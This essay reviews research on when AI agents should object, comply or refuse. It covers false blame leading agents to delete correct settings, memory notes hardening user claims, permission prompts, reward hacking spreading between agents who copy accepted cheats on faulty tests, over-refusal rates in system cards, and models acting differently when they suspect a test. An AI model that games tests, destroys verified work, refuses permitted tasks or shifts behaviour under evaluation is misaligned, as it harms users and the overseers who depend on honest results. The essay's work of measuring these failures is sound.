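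Agents also face complaints about work they have finished. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, gave 14 models tasks in which someone falsely blamed correct work for a later fault. The files explained why the work had been done that way, but the evidence that would settle the dispute was in an outside system the agent couldn't access. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Depending on the model, agents damaged the work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

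In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an error on the setting that specifies which certificate a website uses for encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate was available, but deleted the setting anyway and took the service off HTTPS. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both strong models, sometimes acted against evidence they had found. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in about 20% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence for leaving the work alone. A developer who graded only the agent's explanation could therefore miss the failure. Agents were especially vulnerable when the accusation appeared in the project's own files. They accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of those runs.

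Mao, Qian and colleagues then added a rule that agents must have new, independently checkable evidence before undoing verified work. In tests with two models, the rule cut the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in these tasks was false, so an agent that never touched finished work would have scored perfectly.

A rule of this kind can also block true corrections. Basta and colleagues told models to change an answer only if a fact or argument held up when checked again. This cut how often Llama gave in to users who falsely claimed authority from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted corrections from users who were right from 99% to 38%. Neither group gave reasons, so Llama could only work through the question again. An engineer correcting an agent under such a rule should say what changed, for example by naming the new billing table.

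### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many agents keep notes about their users. These notes can carry an override into later sessions without the objection that came before it.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared giving models a full earlier conversation with giving them only notes from it, written by one of three commercial memory systems. In the earlier conversation, a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief. The model then answered a question to which that belief suggested the wrong answer. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 answered correctly without any history, it switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 18% to 41% of the time with notes, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to about 3% with notes.

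Some of the notes kept the user's belief but lost the assistant's reply. With a memory system called Mem0, the later rate of sycophancy on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the belief (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With another system, Zep, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user accepted the criticism during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. So the notes might keep an objection that the engineer accepts but lose one that the engineer overrides.

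In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied agents that write their own notes. A user made a claim in one session, and the agent then answered related questions in a new one with access only to its notes. The answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but the gap was still 28 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

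In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a standing procedure. In 25%, the note left out that the claim came from the user. Agents were also much more likely to save a procedure than an opinion (57% compared with 23% in one agent framework, and 77% compared with 7% in the other). "We delete old tables without asking" sounds like a procedure, so an agent would probably save it more often than "I don't think we need this table".

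Objecting early seems to help. Later answers relied on the claim in 21.6% of runs when the agent had challenged it in the first chat, compared with 69.5% when the agent had agreed to remember or apply it. Newer models also failed much less often, with the failure rate in one framework falling from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But saving a claim still more than doubled the failure rate among the newest models.

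Retracting a claim in conversation did little once the agent had saved the claim in its notes. In tests with one model, a verbal retraction lowered the failure rate from 36.3% to 33.6%, while asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3%. Bensal and colleagues found a much larger benefit from retractions, probably because their users changed their minds before the memory system had extracted any notes. An engineer who regrets an override should tell the agent and also check its notes.

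These experiments mostly concern beliefs and advice. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studies actions and finds that a harmless earlier interaction can make an agent less careful in a different task. For example, an agent might first help clean up files and later handle a change to a payment. The researchers measure whether the agent takes an irreversible step without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

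### "Don't ask again"

Agent products also ask for approval through permission prompts, which come from the software around the model. Claude Code can show a prompt before it runs a command, even a harmless one that tests some code. These prompts give the person a chance to stop a mistake, but they aren't objections from the model.

The user can approve the command once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the last choice is permanent for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) in the same project directory, but lasts only until the session ends for file edits. Deleting a database table normally takes a shell command, so permission granted hastily for that would last longer than permission to edit a file.

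*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an assistant called Janus that turns one permission decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. The engineer may have approved a deletion because of something true only of that table, but the rule records just the command.

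Many people save broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. In addition, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

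Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer would, but the decline suggests that frequent prompts make people less attentive.

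Anthropic addresses this with auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Auto mode also ignores saved permissions broad enough to let any program run, so those earlier approvals no longer bypass the check. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, so it is unclear how many unnecessary interruptions remain.

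Experienced users still supervise the agent, but they seem to approve less in advance and step in more often while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on data from before auto mode became the default, found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product, since people who dislike supervising an agent may leave early.

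On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Claude analyzed 500,000 completed turns and found that 35% of Claude Code's stops offered a choice between approaches, 13% clarified a vague request and 11% sought approval before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. These figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, or whether people's answers made it less likely to ask again.

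### When other agents see what was accepted

Agents that work in teams can learn from how the system treats another agent's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each contained one faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent that reported the faulty test was therefore making a justified objection.

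Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled anything that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

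Acceptance made agents more likely to copy a cheat, but they could also learn how to pass the test from a rejected one. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheat copied it.

Timing also affected whether an honest agent's warning worked. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it labelled the cheat as accepted. An operator who wants warnings to protect the rest of a team should therefore deal with a warning before accepting the work.

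The effect sometimes carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, the cheating rate was 70% among agents whose first record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Notes had a much larger effect in the study by Mao, Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because many of the later questions in that study were about the same subject as the saved claim.

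Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start and spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that were proving mathematical theorems. One found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that the statement became trivially true and still passed the checker. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

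These results don't show that overriding one agent's warning makes other agents stop warning. In Vaid's experiments, an automatic check accepted work that broke the rules, whereas an engineer who overrides a warning usually has the authority to do so and may know something the agent doesn't, so an agent that then complies hasn't cheated. The closest result is that agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, with no cheat to copy, cheated in 14% of cases, compared with none when the record was empty. This suggests that seeing honest work fail can be enough to change behaviour. A direct test would be to show agents a colleague's warning that the operator had overridden and count how many still warned about a different table.

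### One override and one saved rule

Suppose the agent gives a reasonable warning about deleting `orders_old`, but the warning is outdated because the engineer has just moved billing to a new table. The engineer replies, "Delete it anyway," and, annoyed by the delay, adds "Do not ask before deleting tables" to the agent's standing instructions.

A month later, the agent is cleaning up the same database and finds `customers_old`. The logs show that the customer-support program read it that morning, and nobody has moved that program. The engineer's reason for the override applied only to billing, but the rule applies to every table. What happens next depends on what the engineer saved:

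| What the engineer saved | An unused copy | A table still in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent checks the logs and deletes it | The agent checks the logs and warns |
| Permission to run the deletion command | No permission prompt appears | No permission prompt appears, but the model may still warn |
| "Do not ask before deleting tables" | The agent deletes it | The agent deletes it, if it follows the rule |
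| "Ask before deleting a table only if a program has read it in the last 30 days" | The agent deletes it | The agent asks |

Under the last rule, the agent checks the logs, so it avoids asking the engineer a needless question but still asks the useful one. The rule would fail, though, for a table that a tax program reads once a year.

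## Are over-refusal and sycophancy two ends of one scale?

An agent that asks before deleting a table only if a program has read it in the last 30 days can delete, without asking, a table that a tax program reads once a year. The engineer could lower the agent's threshold for asking by changing 30 days to 400, but the agent would then ask about every table that fell out of use in the past year as well as the tax table. Telling the agent to search the scheduled jobs for the table's name would instead improve its discrimination between tables that are still needed and tables that aren't, because it would find the tax program and add few other questions.

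Developers face the same choice when they train a model. If over-refusal and wrong compliance are two ends of one scale, training a model to give way less often will also make it raise more needless objections. If the model can learn to better tell when an objection is warranted, both errors can become less common.

Sycophancy is only one cause of wrong compliance. A model may also help with malware because it failed to work out what the code was for. Tests with harmful requests therefore measure something broader than sycophancy, and a model can do well on them and still flatter its users.

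### Measuring discrimination and threshold

Let J be the rate of justified objection, meaning the share of cases calling for an objection in which the agent objects. Let R be the rate of over-refusal, the share of all other cases in which it objects anyway. The log odds ratio between them measures discrimination:

$$D = \ln\frac{J}{1-J} - \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

If the agent objects equally often in both kinds of case, D is zero. The average of the same two terms, with the sign reversed, measures the threshold:

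$$T = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{J}{1-J} + \ln\frac{R}{1-R}\right]$$

In the worked example from the section on ratings, the agent objects 60% of the time when asked to delete a live table and 10% of the time when asked to delete a copy. The odds of objecting are 1.5 and 0.111, and their natural logarithms are 0.41 and −2.20. D is the difference between the logarithms, 2.60.

| | J | R | D | T |
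|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 2.60 | 0.90 |
| After ratings that favour compliance everywhere | 36% | 4% | 2.60 | 1.90 |
| After ratings that favour the right response in each case | 80% | 4% | 4.60 | 0.90 |

Undiscriminating ratings subtract 1 from both log odds. The changes cancel out in D but shift T by 1, so only the threshold moves. Discerning ratings add 1 to the first log odds and subtract 1 from the second, which raises D by 2 and leaves T unchanged.

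If D is fixed, the one-scale hypothesis is true. An agent with a D of 2.60 that objects to 90% of deletions of live tables must also object to 40% of deletions of copies. With a D of 4.60 and the same 90% rate, it would object to only 8% of deletions of copies. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on whether the things developers and operators do to a model change its D.

D resembles the measure d′ that Basta and colleagues used, but the two can differ on small changes. The undiscriminating ratings in the table appear to lower discrimination slightly on the d′ scale, from 1.53 to 1.39. A small change in either measure is weak evidence that a model has become better or worse at telling cases apart.

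### What one change does to both errors

The most informative comparisons change one thing about a model and measure both rates. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 contains several. Anthropic tests each model on harmful and benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs the tests once with no system prompt, as a business building on the model might receive it, and once with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product, which includes safety instructions. For harmful prompts, it reports the share of responses that did not help with the harm. For benign prompts, which concern sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, it reports the share that the model refused.

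Two experiments from earlier sections also measured both errors: Meta's training on hearts, and Basta and colleagues' instruction that made Llama recheck before changing an answer. In the table, J for Llama is the share of mistaken users whose corrections it rejected, and R is the same share for correct users.

| Change | J | R | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 8.5 → 9.0 | 0.9 → −0.3 |
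| claude.ai prompt, Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 10.3 → 9.6 | 1.9 → 0.6 |
| claude.ai prompt, Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 12.7 → 10.5 | 2.9 → −0.1 |
| claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | undefined → 11.0 | undefined → 0.2 |
| Meta's weight of 0.1 on hearts | 88.6% → 87.2% | 14.9% → 13.8% | 3.8 → 3.8 | −0.2 → 0.0 |
| Instruction to Llama | 3% → 89% | 1% → 62% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 4.0 → −1.3 |

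In every row, both rates moved in the same direction, as they would if the change had mainly shifted the threshold. Discrimination also changed, but inconsistently. The claude.ai prompt raised D a little for Sonnet 5 and lowered it for Opus 5 and Fable 5. The size of Fable 5's drop is very uncertain, because its starting value of 12.7 depends on an over-refusal rate of 0.01%, whose margin of error is just as large.

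Llama is the clearest case of overcorrection. A developer who measured only how often it gave in to mistaken users would have concluded that its sycophancy was almost gone, and would not have noticed that it now rejected valid corrections.

Reducing one kind of error can be worthwhile even if it increases the other. The claude.ai prompt prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful prompts to Fable 5.1 and added about 3 refusals per 1,000 benign ones. If benign requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, which seems likely among ordinary users, the needless refusals it adds will outnumber the harmful responses it prevents. The prompt may still be worth using, because one harmful answer can do far more damage than one needless refusal.

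The results for disordered eating are different. With the claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses rose from 95.69% to 99.43%, and it refused none of the benign requests with or without the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction not to give exact numbers for food and nutrients if a user seems to have an eating disorder. Like the instruction to search the scheduled jobs, this one specifies the evidence that should trigger caution, so it could plausibly help Claude distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. But refusals rose slightly for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the benign requests include general questions about nutrition and body image, which may be too easy to reveal a problem. A harder test would include a marathon runner who wants exact calorie figures.

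### Comparing one model with the next

Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because models differ in many ways, but they do show that D is not fixed. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful responses than Sonnet 5 (0.47% of harmful prompts compared with 0.80%) and fewer needless refusals (0.34% compared with 1.54%). A different threshold alone could not produce both improvements. Fable 5.1 is more capable, which may help it to recognise what a request is for, but the two models' training also differed.

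Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to about 5.3% of harmful requests, compared with about 3.1% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Over-refusal had almost no room to improve, because Fable 5 already refused only 0.01% of the benign prompts. The newer model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Or its threshold for refusing may have risen, with the benefit showing only on harder benign requests than the test contained.

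Anthropic's experts found that in many of these failures, mostly in conversations about illegal drugs, the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades strictly and counted many responses as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect disagreement about how much detail a harm-reduction answer should contain.

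Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares sycophancy and over-refusal more directly, because it covers both for the same two models. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In coding tasks related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

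All four changes are consistent with a lower threshold for objecting. The model may also have become better at telling when to object, since a large fall in sycophancy alongside a small rise in discouraging replies could mean that most of the new disagreement was deserved. Sonnet 5 also tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for instance by asking what a requested item was for before starting work. Anthropic counts this as an improvement in timing and calibration. An early question disrupts a legitimate user's work much less than a refusal halfway through the job.

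Sonnet 5 became slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, which in practice means harmful instructions from an operator. This result doesn't fit a lower threshold for objecting, because the model objected more to users but a little less to operators.

GPT-5.3 Instant changed in the other direction, towards fewer refusals, but its safety results moved too inconsistently to establish a trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 also moved towards helping more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks and dual-use ones (those with both defensive and offensive uses) of any model compared, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

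### The same trade in a coding agent

Most of these figures come from single chat messages, but Anthropic also tested agents in Claude Code on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones. The malicious requests included writing malware and software to monitor people without their consent. The permitted ones included testing a website for vulnerabilities and analysing the output of an authorised-style security test. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, without the extra safeguards the models may have in normal use. For this test, it lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, its names for the same models with fewer safeguards.

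| Model | Refused malicious requests | Helped with permitted requests | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 5.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 6.4 |
| Fable 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 6.9 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 7.4 |

Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 failed to help with about three times as many permitted ones, which suggests a difference in discrimination. Opus 5 refused less of everything than the other models, so it has a higher threshold. It also has the highest D, but that value is based on only about 2 failures to help in 610 runs. Two more would have lowered it to about 6.7, below Fable 5's.

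Running one prompt ten times also provides less evidence than running ten different prompts. Fable 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of its 610 permitted runs, which could all come from a single prompt that it refused every time. With 61 prompts of each kind, the test can detect a large difference, such as the seven-point gap in refusals between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but it can't reliably rank models that differ by one or two prompts.

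### One model, several thresholds

If a model had a single threshold for refusing, a model that refused less than its rivals in one setting should usually refuse less in others. Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests in Claude Code, but it refused the most in Anthropic's test of malicious tasks for agents that operate a computer (93.75%, compared with 84.68% to 85.71% for the other three models). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports an automated audit in which another model played users and operators across thousands of invented scenarios. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested in that audit.

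Opus 5.5 shows a similar split. It was the most willing model in the comparison to help with security work, including malicious work. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it oversteps its limits, or does things that are difficult to undo, far less often than other recent models. That caution matters more to the engineer about to lose `orders_old`, and a refusal rate for malware requests would be a poor measure of it.

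A model should also have different thresholds for different kinds of objection. Suppose that deleting a live table costs ten hours of repair work, and that a needless question costs the engineer one minute. Asking is worthwhile whenever the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

$$p \times 600 > (1-p) \times 1$$

If p is the probability that a program still needs the table, asking is worthwhile when p is above about 0.17%. Refusing outright is justified only when p exceeds 17%, assuming a needless refusal wastes two hours. Between those thresholds, the agent should ask and then respect the answer. The calculation overstates the value of asking because it leaves out the effect of frequent prompts on attention, which Anthropic measured in Claude Code. Still, it shows how the same agent can reasonably ask often and refuse rarely.

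The right threshold also depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can be set to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and objects to 10% of the harmless requests and 60% of the harmful ones. Flagged users send 50 of the harmless requests and 80 of the harmful ones. If the developer lowers the threshold by 1 for those users alone, the model objects to 76% of all harmful requests and 10.7% of all harmless ones. With one threshold for everybody, it would have to object to 19% of the harmless requests to reach 76% of the harmful ones. The flag adds information, so D across all users rises from 2.6 to 3.3 even though the model is no better at judging any individual request.

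This improvement depends on the quality of the flag, and people flagged by mistake face more needless objections. In the example, flagged users with harmless requests get one 23% of the time, compared with 10% for everyone else. An operator could apply the same idea to an agent by having it ask more often when working on a production database than on a test copy. The flag would then be a fact about the system, which is easier to check than a suspicion about a person.

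### Objecting to part of a request

Both rates count a response as either an objection or compliance. But many requests have a legitimate part and a harmful part, and a model that separates them can avoid both errors. In Anthropic's tests on elections, a simulated user asked for a scene in a novel that included a deceptive phone call about polling places. Fable 5.1 worked on the scene but left out the script for the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel. In another test, it helped with the messaging for a social-media campaign but declined to write a posting schedule that would have disguised the campaign's accounts as independent people.

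The reply about the novel makes clear to the user what is missing, unlike the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. An agent asked to remove twelve old tables could similarly delete eleven and ask about the one that billing still reads. Scoring this as a refusal would overstate over-refusal, and scoring it as compliance would miss a justified objection.

Splitting a request can also fail. One simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Fable 5.1 declined each time, but while declining it described how someone could build such a list. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. In the automated audit, it was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A low rate of over-refusal on single prompts does not show whether a model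 keeps its justified objections when people insist.

### Filters and redrawn rules

The rates above leave out the effect of the filters around a deployed model. In one external test of Fable 5.1, which used attacks hidden in an agent's material, the filters rerouted roughly half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Those runs are not typical of coding work, but they show how much a user's experience can differ from the model's own refusal rate.

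Safety filters also have a threshold for blocking. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter to block legitimate work less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. It accepted a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable of attacks, and kept working on the filter's accuracy. In the terms used here, Anthropic lowered the threshold because the filter's discrimination was not yet good enough for such a capable model.

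The new filter blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, and it caught essentially all of the harmful examples in a separate test. Part of that improvement came from a change in policy, however. Anthropic now allows people to search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders do more often than attackers, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. When a developer permits work it used to forbid, some refusals that used to count as correct become over-refusals, and the model doesn't need better judgment to stop making them. Anyone comparing two versions therefore has to grade both by the same rules.

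Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure measures only the change in how often the filter blocks requests, so it could reflect a much more accurate filter or one that now lets more harmful requests through.

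### Why a one-sided test misleads

An agent that objects to everything will get a perfect score on a test where every case calls for an objection. Anthropic's computer-use test has this weakness because all 112 of its tasks are harmful. Opus 5 refused more of them, but the test can't show whether it recognised more of them as harmful or was warier of every task. In the Claude Code test, Opus 5 is the worst of the four models on malicious requests and the best on permitted ones, so either result alone would be misleading.

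Many tests of sycophancy are also one-sided. They reward stubbornness and miss needless disagreement, such as rejecting a user's valid correction or finding fault with a sound plan. Few refusal tests would catch it either, because the model still answers the request, though in a discouraging way. Anthropic's test on benign prompts, for example, counts only cases in which the model declined to engage, so a full answer that began with a lecture would pass.

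Even a two-sided test's results depend on who grades it. In Anthropic's automated audit, a Claude model grades over-refusal, defined as refusing a request that is unlikely, on balance, to cause harm. Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models. Pasch found that model judges rated ethical refusals more favourably than users did, so a human panel might find more over-refusal than the audit does.

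Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Claude's internal activity during these audits. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, these figures don't show which way the choices changed or by how much. If a model refuses more of everything when it suspects a test, the audit would overstate both its justified objections and its over-refusals.

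### Building a test with both kinds of case

An operator can build a two-sided test from pairs of cases drawn from the agent's own work. Both cases in a pair use the same instruction, word for word, but one fact in the files or logs differs and reverses the right response, as with the live table and the unused copy. If the wording differed, the agent could do well by reacting to alarming words without checking anything. In some pairs, the engineer should also insist after the agent objects. In one case the engineer offers new evidence that the agent can check, such as the name of the new billing table, and in the other the engineer expresses only annoyance. The agent should revise its assessment only in the first case.

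The operator should count questions, warnings and refusals separately, because an agent that replaced half its refusals with short questions would have improved without changing its overall rate of objection. The operator should also hold back some pairs while adjusting the agent's instructions. Otherwise the instructions may end up fitting only the tables used to adjust them.

The number of cases depends on the size of the change that the operator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly this many cases:

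$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change.

| What changes | Rate before | Rate after | Cases for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified objections fall | 60% | 36% | 65 live tables |
| Justified objections rise | 60% | 80% | 80 live tables |
| Over-refusals fall | 10% | 4% | 280 unused copies |
| Over-refusals fall, at rates like those on claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.34% | 11,600 benign prompts |

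The last row requires more cases than a small operator can realistically collect. Writing harder harmless cases, on which the agent errs perhaps one time in ten, is better than collecting thousands of easy ones. Running both versions on the same cases and comparing the results case by case also usually takes fewer cases than the table lists.

An operator needs both kinds of case to detect a change in discrimination. Distinguishing a D of 2.6 from a D of 4.6 takes about 95 live tables and 95 copies for each version, and halving the difference roughly quadruples those numbers. Showing that discrimination has stayed the same is harder. With 100 cases of each kind, the agent trained on undiscriminating ratings would object needlessly only about four times, and that small count would account for more than half of the uncertainty. The estimated change in D would be zero, with a margin of error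 of about 1.3 either way.

D is undefined when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as it was for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a case to each of the four counts, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the test. An agent that asks no needless questions about 50 unused copies could still have a true over-refusal rate of about 6%.

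## Who decides whether an objection was right?

In a test with pairs of databases, the tester decides in advance which deletions call for a warning. In real work, nobody has decided in advance which objections are correct, so a developer who wants to reward the correct ones must label each one as justified or not. The easiest source of labels is the reaction of the person who received the objection.

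### What a thumbs-down is worth

Suppose an agent raises 1,000 objections, 300 of them justified. People give a thumbs-down to 40% of the justified objections and 70% of the unjustified ones (these numbers are invented).

| | Thumbs-down | No thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not justified | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

A developer who labels every objection that got a thumbs-down as unjustified mislabels 120 justified ones. If the developer also treats the absence of a thumbs-down as approval, they mislabel another 210 objections that were unjustified, for a total of 330 errors. Ignoring the reactions and labeling all 1,000 objections unjustified would produce only 300 errors.

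The reactions do contain some information, because 46% of the objections without a thumbs-down are justified, compared with 20% of those with one. A developer who knew the 40% and 70% rates could even work out the share of justified objections, p, from the overall share of thumbs-downs, d:

$$p = \frac{0.7 - d}{0.7 - 0.4}$$

When d is 61%, p is 30%, but if d were only three percentage points higher, p would be 20%. The formula also doesn't show which objections are justified. The developer can learn the two rates only if somebody judges a sample of objections without relying on people's reactions to them.

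Any such sample should include jobs that the agent completed without objecting. If the agent deletes a live database table without objecting, there is no objection to label, so a sample of objections alone would miss the mistake.

### Written rules

When a written rule is used to judge an objection, the result doesn't depend on whether the person was patient or furious. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that public rules help people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the rules if it dwells on the need to justify such a company ethically.

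The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec includes a case where both obeying and refusing are wrong. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait before deciding. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, describes a case closer to agent work, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one if the bank details have changed.

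The revision also adds a root-level principle, 日本時事新聞 reports, under which the model must accept that its judgment does not outrank the legitimate decisions of the people responsible and can be wrong even when the model is confident. It should raise disagreements through legitimate channels where they exist, without hiding information or obstructing correction. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes on the limits of the model's judgment, OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", so it does not treat the user's first reaction as the standard for whether an objection was right either.

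Anthropic's constitution draws a similar line between voicing a concern and refusing as a conscientious objector. If Claude declines, it should say so rather than quietly deliver worse work. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules of action are easier to use for labelling, because two graders can easily agree on whether an agent asked before paying into a changed account but may disagree about what a person of good character would have said.

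Even a precise rule doesn't settle the facts of a case. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model not to apply an instruction it suspects is mistaken. Whether the order to delete `orders_old` is mistaken depends on the logs, so somebody still has to read them. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases, where a developer most needs a label.

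### AI graders

Developers can have a language model apply the rules, as Anthropic did for its relationship-guidance scenarios. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI tests models against its Model Spec by giving the Spec to an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which judges each response. To check the scoring guide (rubric) for each prompt, OpenAI's staff wrote hypothetical responses, and people labelled them as compliant or noncompliant. When the rubric-based verdict differed from the human label, reviewers checked the rubric, the grader's reading of it and the human label for mistakes.

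That last check matters because a developer who always sided with the human label would build people's mistakes into the grader. A grader can also read every log at little cost and doesn't tire of warnings. But Pasch found that model judges are lenient towards ethical refusals, so using a model instead of users could replace a bias against objections with one in their favour.

### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and language models. They tried to take labels mainly from users' reactions and have a model correct them only where they were least reliable. They first sampled 10,000 exchanges and looked at what the user wrote next. About 82% of these messages expressed no clear opinion of the model's response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In some of the negative messages,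 users complained about correct refusals.

They then built the training data in four steps:

1. They kept only English and Chinese conversations, and removed those that needed tools or outside documents.
2. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted each follow-up message into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, unclear, positive engagement or clear satisfaction. Without strong evidence, it was supposed to choose "unclear".
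3. To find more positive examples, the researchers relabelled an unclear message as positive if a message on a similar subject within two turns of it was positive. This added about 12,310 examples. When they checked 20 such cases by hand, 90% supported the idea.
4. The same open model reviewed the rejections and corrections to find complaints about justified refusals. It corrected about 572 labels.

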